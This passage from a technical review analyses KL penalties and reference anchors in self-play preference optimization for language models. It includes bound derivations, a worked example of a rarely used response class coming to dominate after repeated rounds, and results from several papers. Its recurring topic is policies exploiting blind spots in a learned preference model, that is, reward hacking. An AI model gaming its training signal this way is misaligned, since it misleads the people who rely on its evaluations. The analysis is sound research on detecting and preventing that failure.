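Their convergence theorem assumes an equilibrium that uses every response the initial model can give. Every response, including gibberish, would then win exactly half its comparisons with that equilibrium, which is not credible for a language model. Wang and colleagues state a convergence theorem without this assumption. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and Du, 2025) needs it for a method that has no reference policy. In that paper's analysis, the probability of a rarely used response can grow exponentially from an exponentially small value. This speeds up convergence, but a rare response that P̂ overrates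 would grow just as quickly.

### What replacement does to the bounds

With the learned model P̂ as payoff, the solution of each round is

π_k(y) ∝ π_(k−1)(y) · exp( P̂(y ≻ π_k)/τ ).

Substituting each round into the next gives, after K rounds,

π_K(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( [ P̂(y ≻ π₁) + … + P̂(y ≻ π_K) ]/τ ).

The sum in brackets lies between 0 and K, so the density ratio relative to the original reference policy can be as high as

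e^(K/τ).

The sum also equals K times the average win rate of y against the policies π₁ to π_K. So π_K is the best reply to a random choice among these policies, with a penalty of strength τ/K for moving away from π₀. Ten rounds at τ = 0.1 give no more protection than a single penalty of strength 0.01. If the penalty strength changes between rounds, the exponents 1/τ add up.

The blind spot's odds grow by a factor of e^(1/(2τ)) each round, which shows that this protection can be lost. The table is for a class g with an original probability of one in a million, at τ = 0.1.

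| Round | Share of g | True win rate against π₀ | KL from the current reference, in nats | KL from π₀, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015% | 50.0% | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 2.2% | 48.9% | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 76.6% | 11.7% | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.25 | 13.8 |

The first round alone would have been harmless. By the fourth, the policy is almost useless, yet it is only a quarter of a nat from its current reference. Even at τ = 1, where one round changes very little, g dominates after 28 rounds. A developer who replaces the reference policy should therefore keep measuring the trained policy's distance from the original reference.

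Tiapkin and colleagues avoid this drift with the two anchors described earlier. If the penalty towards the previous policy has strength τ', each round has the solution

π_k(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^a · π_(k−1)(y)^(1−a) · exp( P̂(y ≻ π_k)/(τ + τ') ), with a = τ/(τ + τ').

Only a fraction 1 − a of the earlier exponents carries over to the next round. The total exponent can't exceed

[ 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + … ]/(τ + τ') = 1/τ,

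so the density ratio stays below e^(1/τ) however many rounds there are.

### Results with a moving reference

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a policy without a fixed anchor could drift too far and lose quality. They respond with experiments on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B, training for 18 iterations and replacing the reference policy every six. According to the preference oracle used in training, COMAL's Llama policy beat that of INPO, which keeps the original reference, in 64% of comparisons. COMAL's policy beat the original model in 90.4% of comparisons, slightly below INPO's 92.9%.

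COMAL's advantage over INPO was much smaller with GPT-4 as judge. COMAL scored 53.5 on AlpacaEval and 41.3 on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks of open-ended requests, while INPO scored 51.6 and 41.0. The original model scored 25.0 and 21.3. COMAL's largest drop on tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and coding was about three points.

However, the Llama runs hardly test the drift. INPO got rapidly worse after six iterations with a weak penalty, so Liu and colleagues made COMAL's penalty 50 times stronger after the first round. Their settings imply a τ of about 0.0007 in that round and 0.033 afterwards, so the first round contributes 1,500 of the 1,560 total for the exponents 1/τ. The Qwen runs are a better test because the penalty stayed weak throughout. In those runs, COMAL beat INPO 58% of the time under the training oracle and scored 42.2 on AlpacaEval to INPO's 39.8, again with no general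 loss of ability.

Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-2B for three rounds on safety prompts and tested it with evaluators not used in training. GPT-4o preferred the trained model to the starting model in 51.8% of cases after the first round and 79.5% after the third, with ties counted separately. A version with a fixed reference policy did clearly worse. Safety prompts are a weak test of drift in other areas, but in a separate experiment with Llama-3-8B, the average score on six general benchmarks rose slightly over four rounds, from 33.2 to 34.0.

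Adding a moving anchor can also help when the fixed one is kept. Tiapkin and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B with both anchors and compared it with Online IPO, which has only the fixed anchor. A larger Gemma model, not used in training, picked their policy in 56.3% of comparisons. The gain is modest, but the method keeps the bound that the fixed anchor provides.

Replacing the reference policy during training has caused no visible collapse over three or four rounds, but these experiments are short. A rare blind spot can look harmless in early rounds and dominate a later one.

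### Which anchors current methods use

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all leading language models trained by reinforcement learning had a KL penalty towards a predictive base model. Research methods for learning from preferences now vary more. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares nine of them. DPO, its variant Distill-DPO, and IPO measure change from the fixed reference policy. SPPO, SPIN and DNO, which train in repeated rounds, measure it from the previous round's policy. INPO uses both, and SimPO and CPO use neither.

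You can't always tell which group a method belongs to from its stated objective. The objective of Wu and colleagues has a KL penalty towards π_ref, but their idealized update multiplies the average of the previous policies by an exponential of the win rates and contains no term for π_ref. By the argument above, the policy can therefore move further from the original model with every round. Their practical version can include the original model among the past policies it stays close to.

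They trained Gemma-2-9B for three rounds with several of these methods, using GPT-5-mini as judge. On Arena-Hard, INPO scored 48.0, the starting model 45.0, and SPPO 43.9. On AlpacaEval, INPO and SPPO both scored about 56. These results are weak evidence for keeping a fixed anchor, because the methods also differ in other ways. Like Liu and colleagues, Wu and colleagues found that strengthening the regularization as training went on helped prevent deterioration.

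The case for a fixed anchor depends on where the payoff comes from. On tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or programs with tests, a checker replaces the preference model. If the checker is reliable, the policy can't exploit errors in a learned model, so the penalty is mostly unnecessary for accuracy. It is still useful for safety, because a checker that tests only the final answer doesn't limit how the rest of the model's behaviour changes.

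## What have experiments on language models found about the penalty?

Models trained by self-play with a KL penalty usually do better than models trained without one, even according to judges that weren't used in training. The penalty may help because it reduces exploitation of the preference model P̂ or because it makes training work better, and most experiments can't separate these two effects.

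### The first summarization experiment

Munos and colleagues ran the first test on summaries of Reddit posts. They fitted P̂ to 92,820 human comparisons, starting from T5X-XL, a language model with 3 billion parameters. On test comparisons with high-confidence labels, P̂ agreed with the human preference about 78% of the time, compared with about 76% for a reward model of the same size. A preference model with 11 billion parameters was only slightly more accurate.

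The policies were copies of T5X-L, a smaller model from the same family. All of them started from one supervised fine-tuned model, which also served as the reference policy π_ref. Munos and colleagues tried penalty strengths τ of 0.005, 0.008, 0.01 and 0.02 and used 0.008 for all the policies they trained on the game. For an RLHF baseline, they tried values of β from 0.01 to 0.2 and used 0.05. They give win rates only for the chosen values, so their results don't show what a stronger or weaker penalty would have done.

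The experiments did vary the opponent. In self-play, a policy trains against itself, while in Nash-MD it trains against a mixture of itself and π_ref. A mixture weight of 0 is self-play, and with a weight of 1 the policy learns a best reply to π_ref. The table shows how often each policy beat the RLHF baseline, first according to P̂ and then according to PaLM 2 Large, a much larger model that was not used in training. The sampling error is at most about 3 points for P̂ and 2 points for PaLM 2.

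| Weight of π_ref in the opponent | Win rate over RLHF, by P̂ | Win rate over RLHF, by PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 74.1% | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 76.9% | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 75.2% | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 74.4% | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 66.1% | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 45.0% | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 34.0% | 28.4% |
| 1 (best reply to π_ref) | 16.7% | 14.8% |

P̂ rates every policy higher than PaLM 2 does, and the gap is largest for self-play, at 25 points. Exploitation would produce this pattern, because these policies learned to win under P̂ and the baseline did not. But the baseline learned from a reward model, so it may just have learned a different style, which PaLM 2 rates higher than P̂ does.

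Comparisons among the game-trained policies avoid this problem, since they all used the same P̂ and τ. The self-play policy beats the one with a mixture weight of 0.625 in 75.6% of comparisons according to P̂, but in only 54.9% according to PaLM 2. The RLHF baseline beats the best-reply policy in 85.2% of comparisons according to PaLM 2, slightly more than the 83.3% according to P̂. Noise alone in PaLM 2's judgments can't explain both results, because it would pull all win rates towards 50%.

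Munos and colleagues label the P̂ figures as regularized preferences, which include the KL penalties, but the penalties can't explain the gap either. By the same measure, the RLHF baseline scores 97.5% against π_ref. Since a plain win rate cannot exceed 100%, the baseline's penalty is at most 2.5 points, apart from sampling error. Without the penalties, self-play's win rate against the baseline would therefore be at least 71.6%.

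The more serious doubt is whether PaLM 2 is a reliable judge. P̂ was trained on tens of thousands of human judgements of such summaries, while PaLM 2 was given only a short instruction to pick the better one, so P̂ may be right where they disagree. The gap is a good reason to suspect that the win rates are overstated, but only human judges could confirm this.

P̂ shows no sign of overstating self-play's win rate against the reference policy, which is 98.1% under P̂ and 98.3% under PaLM 2. If PaLM 2's judgments are even roughly right, self-play did not end up relying on a blind spot in P̂ like the one in the earlier example, although the bounds at τ = 0.008 would have allowed it.

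### Why the best reply did badly

The policy trained only against π_ref was the weakest of the trained policies. With PaLM 2 as the judge, it won at most 36% of comparisons with any of the others. Munos and colleagues suggest that this may be "preference hacking", in which the policy overfits to one opponent and so adapts too closely to P̂.

The reported win rates don't fit very well with the idea that this policy exploited errors in P̂. It also rates far below the others under P̂, and its win rate over π_ref is slightly higher under PaLM 2 than under P̂ (94.3% against 93.3%). Although it was trained to beat π_ref, every other trained policy has a higher score against π_ref under P̂. An exact best reply would have the highest score after penalties, so training probably stopped well short of one. A policy that already beats a fixed opponent nine times in ten may have little left to learn from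 it, whereas an improving opponent keeps providing useful comparisons.

Self-play also fell short of its target. Under P̂, the policy with a mixture weight of 0.125 beats it 54.7% of the time after penalties, whereas no policy could exceed 50% against an exact equilibrium. With PaLM 2 as the judge, the same policy beats self-play even more often, at 59.2%. Including a little of π_ref in the opponent therefore seems to have produced a better policy, although the comparison rests on one trained model of each kind.

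### Self-play with and without a penalty

*RSPO* (2025) tests the penalty most directly. It adds different penalties to SPPO, a self-play method with no penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy, and keeps everything else the same. In each iteration, the policy generates five responses to every prompt. PairRM, a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters, compares them, and the policy shifts towards the responses that win more often.

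These experiments set the strength of the penalty with a coefficient λ, which is different from τ. The training loss multiplies win rates by a learning rate η, so a given λ corresponds to a τ on the order of λ/η. If η is large, a penalty of λ = 0.5 is very weak compared with those in the earlier tables.

The main measure is the AlpacaEval win rate, in which a GPT-4 model compares each response with one from GPT-4 Turbo. The length-controlled version corrects for the judge's bias toward long responses. The usual penalty, KL(π, π_ref), is called reverse KL in this literature. Forward KL is KL(π_ref, π), which penalizes a policy for dropping responses that the reference policy often gives. The table shows results for Mistral-7B-Instruct after three iterations. The last column measures the overlap among 16 responses to the same prompt, so a lower number means more variety.

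| Penalty | Length-controlled win rate | Overlap between responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 0.758 |
| χ², λ = 0.1 | 30.0% | 0.739 |
| Reverse KL, λ = 0.5 | 34.2% | 0.691 |
| Reverse KL, λ = 0.5, and forward KL, λ = 0.1 | 35.4% | 0.714 |

The model scored 17.1% before training, so the best penalty raised the improvement from about 11 points to 18. With reverse KL alone, Llama-3-8B went from 38.8% to 43.7%, and Gemma-2-2B went from 50.5% to 51.8%. The researchers chose each model's penalty by comparing several on AlpacaEval, which probably inflates the results on that benchmark, but they also report gains on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench.

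Longer training did not make up for the missing penalty. When the researchers ran SPPO for nine iterations, the length-controlled win rate peaked at 29.2% in the third and fell to 22.9% in the eighth. The average response grew from 1,802 characters to 3,402 over the nine iterations. Without the length correction, the win rate stayed at about 30% until the sixth iteration, so a developer who tracked only the uncorrected rate would have noticed the decline much later. Some of the decline may be ordinary overfitting, because the researchers divided their prompts into three sets, one per iteration, and longer runs presumably had to reuse them.

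### Did the penalty prevent exploitation?

*RSPO* warns in its plain-language summary that a model pushed too far by self-play may learn to "exploit imperfections in the feedback signal". It suggests that the penalty helps because the reference policy offsets some of PairRM's errors.

They illustrate this with a small artificial game whose payoffs are slightly wrong. Without a penalty, training moves towards the equilibrium of the wrong game, while a well-chosen penalty stops it close to the equilibrium of the right one. This works because the researchers placed the right equilibrium between the reference point and the wrong equilibrium. If the right equilibrium were further from the reference than the wrong one, the penalty would make the result worse.

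If the penalty offsets errors in the preference model, as the researchers suggest, it should help less when the preference model is better. One result on language models fits this explanation. The researchers also trained Llama policies with GPM-8B, a preference model about 20 times the size of PairRM, and the penalty improved results by 0.44 points, which they describe as modest. Self-play with GPM-8B and no penalty did about as well as penalized self-play with PairRM, so a better preference model could apparently replace the penalty.

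Two other results suggest that the penalty improved training. PairRM itself preferred the penalized Mistral policy to the unpenalized one in 57% of comparisons. This can't happen between exact equilibria, because the preference model used in training never prefers the equilibrium with the stronger penalty. If SPPO had failed only by exploiting PairRM's errors too thoroughly, PairRM would have preferred SPPO's unpenalized policy. The penalty seems to have helped training find responses that both PairRM and GPT-4 rate more highly.

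Policies trained with the best penalty also wrote longer responses than those trained without one. Mistral's responses averaged 1,676 characters before training. After three iterations, they averaged 2,163 without a penalty and 2,286 with the best one. For Llama, the averages were 2,066 and 2,504. If the penalty had worked mainly by limiting a drift towards long responses, the penalized policies would have written shorter ones. For Mistral, responses became longer as the reverse KL penalty got stronger.

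The decline of SPPO after the third iteration is better evidence of exploitation, since GPT-4 rated the later policies lower even though training still optimized for PairRM's preferences. However, PairRM's own ranking of those policies is missing. If PairRM ranked the eighth policy above the third while GPT-4 ranked the third higher, PairRM's errors would be the likely cause of the decline. If both ranked the third higher, the training procedure itself would have failed.

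### Kinds of penalty and their strength

Forward KL had mixed effects. On Mistral, strengthening it made responses shorter and lowered the win rate. *RSPO* combined it with reverse KL to offset the longer responses that reverse KL produced. On Llama, forward KL alone gave 36.8% at λ = 0.01 and 36.6% at λ = 0.1, worse than no penalty. Adding it to reverse KL lowered the result from 43.7% to 41.8%. *RSPO* attributes the worse results to forward KL's failure to meet a convexity condition that the convergence proof requires.

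The exact ranking of these settings is uncertain. When the researchers reduced the forward KL coefficient on Mistral from 0.1 to 0.01, the win rate fell from 35.4% to 32.2%, which is lower than the 34.2% with no forward KL. It is hard to see why a small amount of forward KL would hurt when a larger amount helps, so differences of two or three points between settings may be noise. The difference of six or seven points between reverse KL and no penalty is less likely to be noise.

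The χ² penalty brought only a small gain, although in theory it protects better than KL against errors on rare responses. But this experiment is a weak test of the theory of Huang and colleagues. Very large density ratios can make training unstable, so the researchers clipped the penalty's gradients, which limits the penalty in the cases where it should matter most.

Responses became more varied with a reverse KL penalty, which is consistent with the earlier analysis of near-ties, in which the penalty preserves some of the reference policy's spread. From the first iteration to the third, the overlap between responses fell from 0.747 to 0.691 with the penalty and rose slightly, from 0.751 to 0.758, without one.

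The researchers also scored the Mistral policies with ArmoRM, a reward model they had not used in training. The overall score was 0.716 with no penalty, 0.718 with reverse KL at λ = 0.5, and 0.715 at λ = 1. These differences are far too small to establish that a moderate penalty is best, although the scores rise and then fall, as one would expect if it were. The policy without a penalty scored highest on honesty, one of ArmoRM's separate scales.

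### Other ablations

Other experiments mostly compare training with a penalty to training without one. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024), which introduced the INPO algorithm, removes the KL term from the game and retrains. The table gives the scores with and without the term, for training on a preference model and on a Bradley–Terry reward model.

| Training signal | Benchmark | Without KL term | With KL term |
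|---|---|---|---|
| Preference model | AlpacaEval | 41.6 | 42.6 |
| Preference model | Arena-Hard | 36.5 | 37.8 |
| Reward model | AlpacaEval | 35.4 | 37.6 |
| Reward model | Arena-Hard | 33.6 | 34.7 |

The KL penalty helps every time, but only by one or two points. INPO ties each update to the previous policy even without the penalty, which may be why removing it makes so little difference. The penalty may matter more in longer runs, like those in which Liu and colleagues saw INPO deteriorate.

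*Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) varies the balance between these two anchors, though for models that generate images. At one extreme, the training objective ties the model only to the reference policy, and at the other only to its own previous version. Settings that used both anchors scored higher than either extreme on automatic measures of image quality. This is consistent with Tiapkin and colleagues' case for two anchors, but it doesn't show how strong the overall penalty should be.

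Some evaluations can't reveal whether a model exploits errors in the payoffs. Zhou and colleagues compare their models by win rates under what they call the ground truth preference. This comparison measures how well an algorithm solves the game, but if the game's preferences count as the truth, the payoffs have no errors to exploit. Wu and colleagues state that the KL term in their objective prevents over-optimization, but their benchmark comparisons don't isolate its effect.

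### What the experiments leave unmeasured

Measuring how the penalty affects exploitation requires an independent judge to evaluate models trained at several penalty strengths. Among the language-model self-play experiments described here, only *RSPO* does this, using AlpacaEval and ArmoRM as judges. Munos and colleagues used an independent judge at one strength, and the INPO ablation used one to compare training with and without the penalty. DPO and REINFORCE needed strong penalties in the P3O experiments, but neither method involves the preference game, so those results don't show how the penalty affects exploitation in that game.

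None of these experiments reports how far P̂ overstates the trained policy's win rate over π_ref across a range of τ. Even *RSPO* provides only half of that measurement. The design that Gao and colleagues used for scalar rewards, with a large reward model in place of people, would also work for a preference game. Researchers would also need to report each policy's KL divergence from π_ref and check that training had come close to the equilibrium, because changing τ also changes how far training gets.

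Hiring human judges would be affordable. Estimating a win rate to within 2.5 points takes about 1,500 comparisons, so testing five penalty strengths would take about 7,700, roughly a twelfth as many as Munos and colleagues used to train P̂. The strengths would have to be close together, because a small change in τ can be enough for responses that exploit a blind spot to dominate.
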